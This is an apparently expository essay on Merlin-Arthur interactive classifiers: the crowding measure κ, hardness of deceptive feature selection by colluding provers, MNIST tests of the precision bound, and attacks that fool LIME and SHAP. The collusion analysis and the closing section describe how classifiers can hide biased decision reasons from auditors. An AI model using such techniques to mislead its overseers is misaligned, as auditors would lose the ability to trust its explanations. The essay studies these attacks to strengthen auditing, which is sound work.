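Choose a class l and any set F of features, for example class −1 and the six fish. Let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one feature from F. For a single feature z in F, consider

P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*],

the share of the class-l inputs in F* that contain z. If all the features in F always occur together, this share is 1 for each of them. If no two of them ever occur together, it averages 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of features. A high value therefore means that the features are crowded together, and a low value means that they are spread out.

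The next step compares the two classes:

κ_l(z, F) = P_−l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] / P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*].

For the salmon, the numerator is 1, since the only class 1 image with a fish contains the salmon. The denominator is 1/6, since one in six class −1 images with a fish contains the salmon, so the ratio is 6.

To get one number for the whole set, draw an input y at random from the class-l inputs in F*, and take the largest ratio among the features from F that y contains. Then average over y. Drawing inputs, and not features, prevents features that hardly ever occur from dominating the average. Finally, take the largest average that any choice of class and feature set can produce:

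κ = max over l and F of E_y[ max over z ∈ F with z ⊆ y of κ_l(z, F) ].

Each image of class −1 with a fish contains just one, and each fish has a ratio of 6, so the average for the fish is 6. The fruits also give 6 for class 1. The upper limit in the next subsection implies that no other set gives more, so κ = 6 for this dataset.

The ratio κ_l(z, F) is the factor by which the odds of the wrong class increase when one moves from the group of features to a particular member. If an image contains some fish, the odds that it belongs to class 1, the wrong class for a fish, are 1 to 6. If it contains the salmon, they are 1 to 1. The ratio does not depend on how common the two classes are. This is why κ multiplies the soundness error in Wäldchen and colleagues' bound for imperfect players.

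Every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. If these are the only features, all the ratios are 1 and so is κ. κ is higher for the number pairs that served as a counterexample to debate. In one class, the features "second number 2", "first number 3", "second number 6" and "first number 7" occur in four different pairs, (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). In the other, they occur in only two, (3, 2) and (7, 6). Each feature therefore occurs in a quarter of these pairs in the first class and half of them in the second, which gives a ratio of 2, and κ for these data is also 2.

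Calculating κ is harder for realistic data because κ is a maximum over every possible set of features. Even the 12 fish and fruits form 4,095 non-empty sets. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they currently cannot confirm that any given dataset has a small κ.

### An upper limit on κ

They can prove an upper limit, however. If no input contains more than K features, then κ ≤ K.

To see why, fix a class l and a set F, and let every class-l input in F* nominate the feature with the largest ratio among those it contains. Let w(z) be the share of these inputs that nominate z. The average in the definition of κ is then the sum, over all features z in F, of

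w(z) × P_−l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] / P_l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*].

An input can nominate only a feature that it contains, so w(z) is never larger than the denominator. Cancelling the two therefore cannot decrease the sum, and it leaves P_−l[z ⊆ x | x ∈ F*] summed over all features in F. This is the average number of features from F per input, among inputs of the other class that contain at least one, and it cannot exceed K. In the fish example, the only such input contains six fish, so the limit is 6 and κ reaches it.

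How useful the limit is depends on what counts as a feature. For cut-outs of a fixed size and shape, an image contains roughly as many features as it has pixels. *Interactive Classification 3* gives runs of consecutive words as another manageable case, with a number of features that grows with the square of the length of the text. If any set of pixels may be a feature, the number is exponential:

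| Features allowed | Features in one input |
|---|---|
| Runs of consecutive words in a 20-word sentence | 210 |
| Cut-outs of 7 × 7 pixels from an MNIST image (28 × 28) | 484 |
| Any set of at most 50 pixels from an MNIST image | more than 10⁷⁹ |
| Any set of pixels from an MNIST image | about 10²³⁶ |

Wäldchen calls the limit unusable for arbitrary subsets, and it is demanding even for cut-outs. With balanced classes, a soundness error of 1/κ or more is compatible with features that are no better than chance. If we know only that κ is at most 484, the soundness error must be below about 0.2% before we can conclude anything about precision.

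Wäldchen and colleagues use another invented dataset to show that κ itself can be large, so the exponential limit is not just a crude estimate. One class contains every image with exactly m red pixels, and the other contains an all-red image. Each feature is a set of m red pixels. It occurs in only one image of the first class, while the all-red image contains every feature. κ is therefore the number of ways to choose m pixels from d, which is largest when m is half of d. For an image of 4 by 4 pixels and m = 8, κ is 12,870.

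Adding the same images in blue, with the classes swapped, turns this into a very large version of the fish and fruit example. Each class then has 12,871 images, Arthur fails on one image in each, and every feature he accepts has a precision of 1/2.

Real data hardly ever look like this. A few web pages stuffed with every popular search term might come close, since they would combine many features that genuine pages contain one at a time. *Interactive Classification 3* expects κ to be small in real datasets, far below exponential, but calls its analysis highly speculative and untested on such data. To exploit a large κ, Merlin and Arthur would also have to find a suitable set of features, which is itself a hard computational problem.

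If Arthur never fails against a perfect Morgana, κ does not matter. D′ then contains all the data except inputs with probability zero, and every feature Merlin sends determines the class.

### When Morgana can try everything

The surest way to get a perfect Morgana is exhaustive search. She shows Arthur each permitted feature of an input in turn until he names the wrong class or none are left. This is feasible for small tables, and Wäldchen and colleagues note that such data is common in recruitment and criminal justice, where explanations are crucial.

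The paper's example is a census dataset with 14 columns, of which a prover may show at most seven. The paper gives 3,432 as the maximum number of possible features per person, but this counts only the selections of exactly seven columns. Morgana must also try smaller selections, because Arthur might answer "don't know" when shown seven columns but be fooled by three of them. Counting every selection from zero to seven columns gives 9,908. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because for 10,000 people Arthur would have to classify about 99 million selections, which is not much work for a network the size of the one in the paper's census experiment, with about 23,000 parameters.

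Both provers in the experiment were optimisation routines rather than exhaustive searches, even though each could show only one column and Morgana could have tried them all in about a dozen steps. The census data also violate one of the theorem's assumptions if the task is to predict income, because some people have identical entries but different incomes, though this affects only 0.6% of the records.

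The number of selections grows quickly with the size of the table. With 30 columns, of which at most ten may be visible, there are 53 million selections per person. For 50 freely chosen pixels of an MNIST image, an exhaustive search is infeasible. Cut-outs again require far fewer attempts: Morgana would need 484 for a 7 × 7 cut-out from an MNIST image, and 37,249 for a 32 × 32 cut-out from a 224 × 224 photograph. Allowing only cut-outs of a fixed shape therefore makes a perfect Morgana feasible and also lowers the limit on κ, but Merlin can no longer combine evidence from separate parts of the picture.

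A more efficient search cannot always replace the exhaustive one. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset in which each image in the first class has exactly k bright pixels, whose brightness values add up to a fixed number s. Each of these images has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same k pixels among many other bright ones. Merlin shows all k bright pixels if the image is in the first class, and any k + 1 bright pixels if it is in the second. Arthur can then classify every image correctly by checking whether he has received k + 1 pixels or k pixels whose values add up to s.

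The k pixels give no evidence of the class, since they occur once in each. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find a selection of the bright pixels in a full image that adds up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. Merlin never has to solve it, because a sparse image has no other bright pixels. If Morgana cannot solve it, she will almost never fool Arthur and the measured soundness error will be close to 0, whereas a perfect Morgana would win on every full image.

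## Could a dishonest prover and verifier exploit the gap in the bound?

Wäldchen and colleagues' lower bound on precision weakens as κ grows, and nobody can calculate κ for real data, which leaves room for collusion. Suppose a company trains both Merlin and Arthur and wants to hide what its decisions are based on. If it could find a set of features like the fish and fruit, the two players would have low error rates while exchanging features that reveal nothing about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues conjectured that finding such a set is computationally hard even when one exists. Wäldchen partly proved this in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*.

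### A dataset as a graph

Wäldchen describes a dataset as a graph, a collection of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. He looks at one class at a time. Some vertices stand for inputs in the class (in-class inputs), some for inputs outside it (out-class inputs), and the rest for features, which he calls certificates. Edges connect each input to the features it contains. The analysis doesn't depend on what the features are made of, so it applies to both pixels and words.

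Merlin picks one feature for each in-class input, and Arthur accepts or rejects each feature as evidence for the class. Morgana is perfect, so she wins on an out-class input whenever it contains a feature that Arthur accepts. Assuming a perfect Morgana rules out another form of collusion, in which Merlin and Arthur use features that a weak Morgana fails to find, as in the subset sum example.

In deceptive certificate selection, the colluders receive a dataset and limits on the completeness error and the soundness error. Within these limits, they try to minimize the average precision of Merlin's features, which means maximizing 1 − Pr(M).

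### From dense groups to deceptive features

The proof starts from a well-known puzzle called densest-k-subgraph: in a given graph, find the k vertices with the most edges among them. In a network of acquaintances, these would be the k people with the most acquaintanceships within their group. The puzzle is NP-hard, since a solution would also reveal whether the network contains k people who all know one another. Wäldchen turns any such puzzle into a dataset:

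1. Each vertex becomes an out-class input.
2. Each edge becomes two in-class inputs and two features, and both inputs contain both features. The informative feature occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The uninformative feature also occurs in the two out-class inputs that stand for the ends of the edge, so its precision is 2/4.
3. The limit on the completeness error is 1/(2|E| + 1), where |E| is the number of edges. The limit on the soundness error is k/|V|, where |V| is the number of vertices.

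With 2|E| in-class inputs, a single failure would exceed the limit on the completeness error, so Arthur must accept every feature Merlin sends. Whenever Arthur accepts an uninformative feature for an edge, Morgana wins on both of that edge's endpoints, and she may win on at most k out-class inputs. Merlin can therefore use uninformative features only for edges within some group of k vertices. To minimize his average precision, he has to find the group with the most edges.

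Take a graph with the five vertices a, b, c, d and e, the five edges ab, ac, bc, cd and de, and k = 3. The resulting dataset has five out-class inputs, ten in-class inputs and ten features. An honest Merlin would send only informative features and achieve perfect scores. A dishonest one can choose among ten groups of three vertices, including these:

| Group | Edges within the group | Lowest average precision |
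|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 0.7 |
| c, d, e | 2 | 0.8 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 0.9 |

With the group a, b, c, he sends uninformative features for six of the ten in-class inputs, so Pr(M) = (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/10 = 0.7. In general, if he sends uninformative features for l edges, then

1 − Pr(M) = l/(2|E|).

Wäldchen's paper gives this value as l/2, which would be 1.5 here, but 1 − Pr(M) cannot exceed 1. The formula is missing a division by |E|. This does not affect the proof, because |E| is the same for every strategy on a given graph.

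Ten groups are easy to check. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ groups of 30.

### How hard is it?

An algorithm that always found the most deceptive strategy would also solve densest-k-subgraph. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Colluders may not need the best strategy, so it also matters how closely they can approximate it. Under the construction, an algorithm that always came within a factor f of the highest possible 1 − Pr(M) would also find groups with at least 1/f of the maximum number of edges. In *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues gave the best known algorithm for the puzzle, which achieves a factor of about n^(1/4) on a graph with n vertices. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better.

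Wäldchen states his result in terms of m, the number of features. There are two features per edge and fewer than n²/2 edges, so m < n² and therefore m^(1/8) < n^(1/4). If the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm for deceptive certificate selection can guarantee a factor better than m^(1/8−ε), for any ε > 0.

He also considers colluders who have decided how low the average precision should be and want to avoid detection, so they minimise the soundness error, which an auditor would measure. This case starts from a puzzle called min-k-union, in which one chooses k sets from a collection so that together they contain as few different elements as possible. If the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {5, 6, 7} and k = 2, the best choice is the first two, which together contain only four elements.

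The construction is much the same. Each element becomes an out-class input, and each set of r elements becomes r in-class inputs with an informative and an uninformative feature. The uninformative feature also occurs in the r out-class inputs that represent the set's elements. Merlin must use uninformative features for at least k sets to lower the precision enough, and Morgana wins on every element of those sets. The paper's target for 1 − Pr(M) is k divided by the number of sets. This is twice what k sets can achieve, but this error is harmless too. The resulting factor of m^(1/4−ε) is a stronger result, but it depends on a stronger conjecture.

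### The two conjectures

Under the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one containing an unusually dense group of k vertices if the group's log-density is below that of the random graph. The log-density is the power to which the number of vertices must be raised to give the average number of edges per vertex. A random graph with 10,000 vertices and an average of 100 edges per vertex has a log-density of 1/2, because 100 = 10,000^(1/2). A group of 100 vertices has the same log-density if its vertices average 10 edges within the group. A group with slightly fewer edges should therefore be undetectable in polynomial time, even though vertices in a typical group of 100 average only about one. The conjecture concerns the limit of large graphs, so these numbers are only an illustration.

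The stronger conjecture is the same claim about hypergraphs, whose edges can connect more than two vertices. *Improved approximation algorithm for the Dense-3-Subhypergraph Problem* (2017) states it for edges with three vertices.

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted either conjecture. The version in *Sherali-Adams Integrality Gaps Matching the Log-Density Threshold* (2018) covers groups of up to √n vertices, since other methods can detect larger groups below the threshold. The best evidence comes from *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023), by Jones, Potechin and colleagues. They studied Sum-of-Squares, a family of optimisation methods strong enough to match the guarantee of the best known algorithm, and proved that it fails on random graphs where the conjecture predicts failure, even when given far more than polynomial time. A different kind of algorithm might still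 succeed, and the result is about ordinary graphs, so it does not directly support the hypergraph conjecture.

Conventional assumptions give much weaker hardness results. Nobody has shown that approximating densest-k-subgraph is NP-hard even for a factor of 1.001, as Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) report in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time to solve, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor. Wäldchen's construction preserves ratios, so the same is true of deceptive selection. Ruling out a factor that grows as a power of m still requires something like the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) traces to a heuristic for predicting which random cases are hard.

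If the conjecture is true, the factor can be improved slightly. In the graphs where Jones and colleagues' result matches the factor of n^(1/4), each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/√n. Such a graph has about n^1.5/2 edges, so m is about n^1.5 instead of n². Then n^(1/4) equals m^(1/6), and the same construction rules out any factor better than m^(1/6−ε).

### What the hardness result leaves open

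Wäldchen warns that his results do not yet rule out deception. They concern the worst case, so there may be many datasets on which deception is easy. The fish and fruit dataset is one of them, because each ordinary image contains only one object and Merlin has nothing to search for.

The theorem also compares the colluders with the best possible deception, but they may not need to come close to it. An auditor can calculate the precision of all the features Arthur accepts, taken as a group. In the worst case, the precision of Merlin's individual features can fall short of 1 by on the order of m times as much as the group's does, where m is the number of features. With a million features, the group might fall short by 0.000001 and the individual features by 0.5. The hardness factor m^(1/8) is then only about 5.6. Colluders who missed the optimum by that factor would still lower the average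 precision to 0.91, a shortfall about 90,000 times the one the auditor calculates. Wäldchen acknowledges this gap and says that closing it requires a stronger result.

Another weakness of the construction is that the deception would have little effect. The random graph with 10,000 vertices and an average of 100 edges per vertex has about 500,000 edges, and the hidden group of 100 vertices contains at most about 500 of them. The group is hard to find, but even if Merlin found it, 1 − Pr(M) would be only 500/1,000,000, so his average precision would be 0.9995.

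This is true of the construction in general. Suppose some group of k vertices contains a fixed share s of all edges, which is what serious deception would require. One can then find a good part of those edges quickly:

1. Call a vertex busy if it has at least s|E|/(2k) edges. The group's other vertices account for less than half of the edges within the group, so we can ignore them.
2. The graph has at most 4k/s busy vertices, because otherwise they would have more edges than the graph contains.
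3. If we choose k of the busy vertices at random, we catch on average roughly s²/32 of the edges in the best group, or more.

That fraction can be small, but it does not shrink as the dataset grows. The hardness factors that grow with m therefore apply only to datasets where even the best deception becomes negligible. Serious deception might still be hard on other datasets, but the proof contains no example of such a dataset.

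Wäldchen nevertheless argues that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative", because 1 − Pr(M) is at most 1 even for the best deception, and efficient algorithms fall well short of the best. This does not follow, because a worst-case theorem implies only that every efficient algorithm falls short on some datasets, and the dataset under audit may not be one of them.

He suggests two ways to strengthen the argument. One is to prove hardness for typical datasets. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture is a promising start because it already concerns random graphs, but this approach would require knowing what the graphs of inputs and features look like for real data. The other is to design the best possible algorithm for deception and prove that no efficient algorithm can beat it. We would then know how uninformative the features can become when the colluders have limited computing power. Chlamtáč,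 Dinitz and Makarychev (2017) proved this kind of result for min-k-union, assuming the hypergraph conjecture.

### A deceptive code must also work on new data

Wäldchen and colleagues also give an informal argument, which they call a learning barrier. The colluders in the theorem know the entire dataset, including which inputs contain which features. Real players learn their code from training data, while the auditor measures their errors on test data.

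Suppose Merlin and Arthur have memorised a long list of uninformative features that work on the training images. A new image may contain none of them. Arthur's completeness error then rises if he rejects features that are not on the list, and the soundness error rises if he accepts them freely, because Morgana can use them too. Intricate sets of pixels fitted closely to the training images are therefore unlikely to keep both errors low on new images.

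A simple rule can get past both barriers. "Any fish means class −1" applies to new images, an image classifier can learn to recognise fish, and the rule takes little computation to find. Wäldchen concludes that the two barriers together make a high κ difficult to exploit. That is plausible for complicated codes, but for simple ones we have to rely on real data rarely looking like the fish and fruit example.

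### Can anyone estimate κ?

If κ could be shown to be small for a given dataset, arguments about computational hardness would be unnecessary. For the datasets in Wäldchen's proof, κ is easy to calculate. In a set of uninformative features that belong to l edges among k vertices, each feature occurs in 2 of the k out-class inputs and 2 of the 2l in-class inputs, so the ratio in the definition of κ is (2/k)/(1/l) = 2l/k. This is the average number of these edges meeting at each vertex. Adding informative features to the set does not raise the ratio, so κ is the largest value of 2l/k in any part of the graph. For the graph with five vertices, it is 2.

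Finding a graph's densest subgraph is much easier when the subgraph's size is not fixed in advance. Laekhanukit and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that finds the densest subgraph containing any given vertices. An auditor could run it for each vertex in turn and so calculate κ exactly for these datasets, although finding the best deception within a given soundness limit remains hard.

For real images, nobody has the graph or can measure precision directly, because most features large enough to indicate the class occur only once in the data. When features are small enough to count, one can calculate the ratio for a particular set of them, but this only shows that κ is at least that large. The bound requires an upper limit on κ, and the only general one available is the number of features per input.

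No later method for estimating κ seems to have appeared. Wäldchen and colleagues assume κ is small and test this indirectly, by comparing their bound with the measured precision on data where small features occur often enough to be counted.

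## Does the bound hold on handwritten digits?

Nobody can calculate κ for real data, so Wäldchen, Zimmer and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST, where they could check the answer. Small features recur in MNIST, so the researchers could count how often these features indicate the right class and compare the result with the precision that Arthur's error rates guarantee. *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), the first version of the 2024 paper, makes this comparison for two arbitrarily chosen pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9.

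### The bound for imperfect players

The bound in the 2024 paper is

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B),

where B is the class imbalance, the frequency of the commoner class divided by that of the rarer one. The relative success rate, α, describes how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin. Take all inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of some class, say "4". Morgana will get Arthur to say "4" on a certain share of the 2s among them, and Merlin will do so on a certain share of the 4s. α is Morgana's share divided by Merlin's, for whichever class gives the lower result.

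A perfect Morgana has an α of at least 1, because she finds a misleading feature whenever there is one. If she instead tries 100 of the 484 possible 7 × 7 cut-outs at random, and only one of the 484 would fool Arthur, she finds it with a probability of about 0.21. α could then be as low as 0.21, and each of her successes would count almost five times in the bound.

For balanced classes, the proof has four steps:

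1. Merlin fails to convince Arthur on at most a share ε_c of the inputs. The bound assumes the worst about the features he sends there, a precision of 0.
2. The features with which he succeeds, taken as a group, occur in at least 1 − ε_c of the inputs of their own class. They must be rare in the other class, or Morgana would use them more often. The second share is therefore at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)) times the first.
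3. An individual feature can be worse evidence than the group. κ limits by how much on average, so the average odds of the wrong class are at most t = κε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)).
4. Odds of t correspond to a probability of t/(1 + t), which is the fraction in the bound.

In the earlier test set of 2s and 4s, the completeness error was 0.05 and the soundness error 0.02. What these errors guarantee depends heavily on κ/α:

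| κ/α | Lower bound on average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.49 |

Drawing a curve requires numerical values for κ and α, but the 2024 paper says only that they are bounded by a constant. The 2022 version states that the comparison assumes both are close to 1, so the published curves presumably use a ratio of 1. The conference poster by Wäldchen and colleagues multiplies by α where the paper divides by it. This looks like a leftover from 2022, when they defined the ratio the other way round. It makes no difference at α = 1, but anyone who used the poster's formula with a weak Morgana would get a bound that is too high.

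### Training the three players

Arthur's network produces a probability for each class and one for "don't know". When Merlin sends the feature, Arthur's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gives to the correct class. When Morgana sends it, his loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of the probabilities he gives to the correct class and "don't know", since either answer is acceptable against her. Merlin selects pixels that make the first loss small, and Morgana selects pixels that make the second one large.

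Arthur minimises a weighted sum of the two:

(1 − γ) × Merlin-loss + γ × Morgana-loss.

Wäldchen and colleagues set γ to 0.75 because they wanted good soundness in every case. This gives Arthur's loss on Morgana's pixels three times the weight of his loss on Merlin's. Suppose the image is a 4, and Arthur gives "4" a probability of 0.8 when he sees Merlin's pixels. When he sees Morgana's, he gives the wrong answer "2" a probability of 0.1. His total loss is 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.11, or about 0.13. If Morgana can raise the probability of "2" to 0.9, the total rises to 1.78. If instead Arthur gives "4" a probability of only 0.1 when he sees Merlin's pixels, the total rises to 0.65.

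Training goes through the following cycle:

1. Arthur learns to classify whole images, before either prover takes part.
2. Merlin and Morgana select pixels from each image in a batch.
3. Arthur adjusts his network to reduce the weighted loss on these masked images.
4. If the provers are networks, they adjust too, Merlin to lower his loss and Morgana to raise hers.
5. After a pass through the training data, Arthur practises on whole images again, and the cycle restarts at step 2.

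The paper's appendix mentions five rounds in one place and twelve in another. Each run took less than 15 minutes.

The provers produce a soft mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, because a yes-or-no choice of pixels has no gradient to follow. The program then sets the k largest values to 1 and the others to 0. With k = 2, a soft mask of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 becomes 1, 1, 0 and 0. Arthur sees the chosen pixels unchanged and a fixed value of 0.3 everywhere else. An additional penalty on the sum of the mask values encourages the provers to show little.

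Anyone repeating the experiment may need to convert γ, because the code published by Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues seems to define it differently from the paper. The code's example commands set γ to 2, which would make Merlin's weight negative in the formula above. That value would make sense if the code's γ is the ratio of the two weights. A ratio of 2 corresponds to 0.67 in the paper's notation, and the paper's 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 3.

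### Four ways to build the provers

| Design | Merlin | Morgana |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | searches each image separately | searches each image separately |
| Networks | one trained U-Net | one trained U-Net |
| Hybrid | one trained U-Net | searches each image separately |
| Class-specific networks | the U-Net of the correct class | the most misleading U-Net of another class |

The optimisers use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a function within fixed limits. Here, every mask value must lie between 0 and 1, and the values must add up to at most k. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each pixel's mask value would affect the loss, finds the k pixels that would help most, and shifts the mask part of the way towards them, which always keeps it within the limits. The experiments used up to 200 steps per image.

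A U-Net is a network built for image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. It produces the whole mask in one pass, but it has to learn from the training images a rule for choosing pixels that also works on new ones. The U-Nets were trained without the final rounding to k pixels, so the masks they optimised differed slightly from the ones Arthur received.

Morgana is difficult to train as a network. Once Arthur has become hard to fool, she gets little training signal and her network diverges. If Arthur later develops a weakness, her network has to recover before she can exploit it. An optimiser starts afresh on each image and can find the weakness at once, so Wäldchen and colleagues also built the hybrid.

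The class-specific networks were meant to solve the same problem. The network for "4" is trained to convince Arthur that any image is a 4, so it can still succeed on real 4s when Arthur cannot be fooled. This design was considerably less stable than one U-Net per prover. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect this is because every network both helps and attacks Arthur, so it may react more strongly when he shifts between accepting too little and too much. The 2022 figure includes all four designs, but the 2024 poster omits this one.

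The optimising Merlin and the class-specific networks need the correct label to choose pixels during both training and testing. Completeness measured with them therefore doesn't measure accuracy on unlabelled images, where Merlin would first have to predict the digit.

### Counting matches

Wäldchen and colleagues define another image as matching a feature if it has the same values at all the selected positions. This is a strict condition for greyscale images, since even a slightly different shade prevents a match. It is easier to meet on MNIST because the digits are centred and most of each image is background of exactly the same black.

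Besides the feature that occurs in 13 images, all 4s, the paper shows one that occurs in 16, all 2s. Both have an estimated precision of 1, but the counts are small. If the 13 include the image from which Merlin took the feature, 12 others remain, and all 12 would still be 4s about 5% of the time if the feature's true precision were only 0.78. The same calculation for the feature found in 2s gives a precision of 0.82. Averaging over many features reduces the effect of chance.

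It does not remove the bias that arises if the count includes the original image, which always has the right class. A worthless feature with a true precision of 0.5 would then have an expected estimate of 0.55 with nine other matches, 0.75 with one, and 1 with none. The bias is largest for features that rarely recur, so it tends to grow with mask size.

As a sanity check, Wäldchen and colleagues also compared Merlin's features with the pixels that established explanation methods select at the same mask sizes. Both contained similar amounts of information, so the game's advantage on these digits is its guarantee rather than better features.

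### Where the bound is close and where it is loose

The poster shows results for masks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels, out of 784 in an image. The bound lies close to the measured precision for large masks but drops sharply for very small ones, where the precision stays well above it.

Wäldchen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Arthur, who tends to stop predicting one of the two classes when he sees only a few pixels. If he never answers "4", Morgana can never fool him with a 2, and his training penalises being fooled more heavily than missing evidence. But the bound uses only the worse class's completeness error. If Arthur recognises 99% of the 2s and 20% of the 4s, with a soundness error of 0.02 and κ/α = 1, the bound is 0.11, which is too low to guarantee that the features are informative.

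Part of this loss can be avoided by using each class's own completeness error, since the proof treats the classes separately until its last step. This gives 0.97 for the 2s, 0.11 for the 4s and an average of 0.54. The average is still pessimistic, mostly because the calculation assigns a precision of 0 to every feature that fails to convince Arthur. If those features were uninformative, with a precision of 0.5, the average would be about 0.2 higher. Wäldchen and colleagues instead suggest training Arthur to be equally complete in both classes. They note that this is difficult because a single training batch is not enough to determine his error rates over the whole dataset.

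The bound is closest when both provers use the same method. In the hybrid it is more pessimistic, because Morgana can optimise her pixels directly on each test image while Merlin relies on what he learned from the training images. This raises both the soundness error, when Morgana succeeds, and the completeness error, when Merlin fails. A Morgana this strong probably has an α above 1, which would improve the bound, but a curve drawn with κ/α = 1 leaves out that improvement.

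The opposite problem may affect the design with two U-Nets. If Morgana's network has diverged, Arthur's soundness error will appear lower than it should. Her learning rate in the published settings is also one millionth, a hundredth of Merlin's. A close bound is therefore weaker evidence in this design than it would be if Morgana were an optimiser.

### Stability

Wäldchen and colleagues trained each design ten times to distinguish 6s from 9s. Except for the class-specific networks, results generally varied little between runs, although the spread was large for small masks and shrank as they grew. With large masks, Arthur can play almost perfectly, so no player has much reason to change strategy. With small masks, he keeps reducing one type of error while increasing the other. Giving Morgana's loss more than half of the weight made training more stable.

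The bound doesn't require an equilibrium, so one could save the players as they were after a round when both errors were low. Wäldchen and colleagues did not need to do this and always measured the errors after the same number of rounds. Anyone who does choose the best round should measure the errors again on new images, because the lowest of many measurements is partly luck.

Even without such selection, errors on test images are only estimates. MNIST has roughly 1,000 test images per class. With that many, the paper's formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 0.047, which must be added to each measured error rate to be 95% sure of covering all four true rates (two per class). With measured errors of 0.05 and 0.02, this lowers the bound from 0.93 to 0.83. Ten training runs do not remove this uncertainty if they all use the same test images.

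### Does the agreement mean that κ/α is small?

The comparison can show that κ/α is large but not that it is small. A larger ratio only lowers the bound, so a measured precision above the curve for κ/α = 1 is also above the curve for κ/α = 100. If the errors are again 0.05 and 0.02, a measured precision of 0.85 would mean that the ratio is at least 5.3, while 0.97 would be compatible with any ratio of 1 or more.

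The close agreement for large masks is not much more informative, because when both errors are near zero, the bound is near 1 for any moderate ratio. The measured precision is also near 1, partly because the features are good and perhaps partly because few other images contain them.

κ is also a maximum over all possible sets of features, and the trained players use only one set per class. They may have ended up with harmless features even though MNIST contains sets that would allow deception. Nor did they have any reason to look for such sets, unlike the colluders in Wäldchen's hardness proof. The experiment is evidence that ordinary training does not stumble into a deceptive code on these digits.

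A more direct test seems possible, because the proof applies κ only to the features with which Merlin succeeds, and the 2024 definition of α concerns the same features. On MNIST, one could count how many images of each class contain each of these features, how many contain at least one, and how often Morgana fools Arthur on those images. These counts would measure the crowding and the relative success rate for the particular players being tested. In 2022, Wäldchen and colleagues wrote that they could not evaluate α numerically, but their definition then covered every set of features that Arthur accepts.

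Both the published comparison and this more direct test depend on features that recur, and informative features in photographs rarely do. Anyone who applies the bound to photographs therefore has to assume a value of κ/α that they can't check this way.

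## Can a classifier hide its real reasons from an auditor?

A company whose classifier discriminates has a reason to hide it. With many popular explanation methods, the company can make the classifier look fair while changing few of its decisions. Wäldchen and colleagues claim that a Merlin-Arthur classifier prevents this. They tested the claim on census records, with a classifier they had deliberately trained to favour men.

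### How to fake an ordinary explanation

LIME and SHAP are two popular tools for explaining a single decision without looking inside the classifier. Both make many altered copies of the record, run the classifier on them and fit a simple formula to its outputs. The formula scores each column's contribution to the decision. LIME adds random noise to the columns, while SHAP replaces some of them with typical values from the rest of the data.

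Many of the altered records look like nothing in the real data, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, took advantage of this. They combined a biased rule f with a harmless rule ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The model applies the biased rule to real applicants and the harmless rule to most of the records that LIME and SHAP use to probe it. Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier made of 100 decision trees to tell the two kinds of record apart.

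One test of the attack used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule predicted reoffending from race alone, and the harmless rule used an invented column unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented column first for every test record. In one example, race's weight went from −0.42 to 0 and the invented column's went from 0 to 0.42. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place in 84% of records, but in only 67% when the harmless rule combined two invented columns.

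Disguising the classifier from SHAP also made it follow the biased rule less often. It agreed with the rule on 91% of COMPAS test records, and on only 75% in a dataset about crime in American communities. When disguised from LIME, it agreed with the rule 100% of the time on all three datasets that Slack and colleagues tested.

The other common attack changes the training objective. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) continued training a trained network with a penalty on the gradient for a sensitive column. This gradient measures how much a tiny change in the column would affect the network's loss. If the column holds 0 for women and 1 for men, the network's output can be flat near both values and still differ between them, because the change happens at intermediate values that no record contains.

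Before the attack, LIME ranked sex among the five most important columns for about 4,000 training records in the same census data that Wäldchen and colleagues used. After the attack, it did so for 29. The same modified networks also fooled SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Test accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, although about one prediction in ten changed. The networks still used the column, since they were more accurate than networks trained with it held constant. Dimanov and colleagues found that some networks became fairer and others less fair, while sex looked unimportant in all of them.

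Heo, Joo and Moon manipulated image classifiers in a similar way in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). They raised the objection that the extra training might change the network's real reasons along with the displayed ones, which would make the new explanation correct. This objection applies to all such attacks, so one has to check separately what the network relies on.

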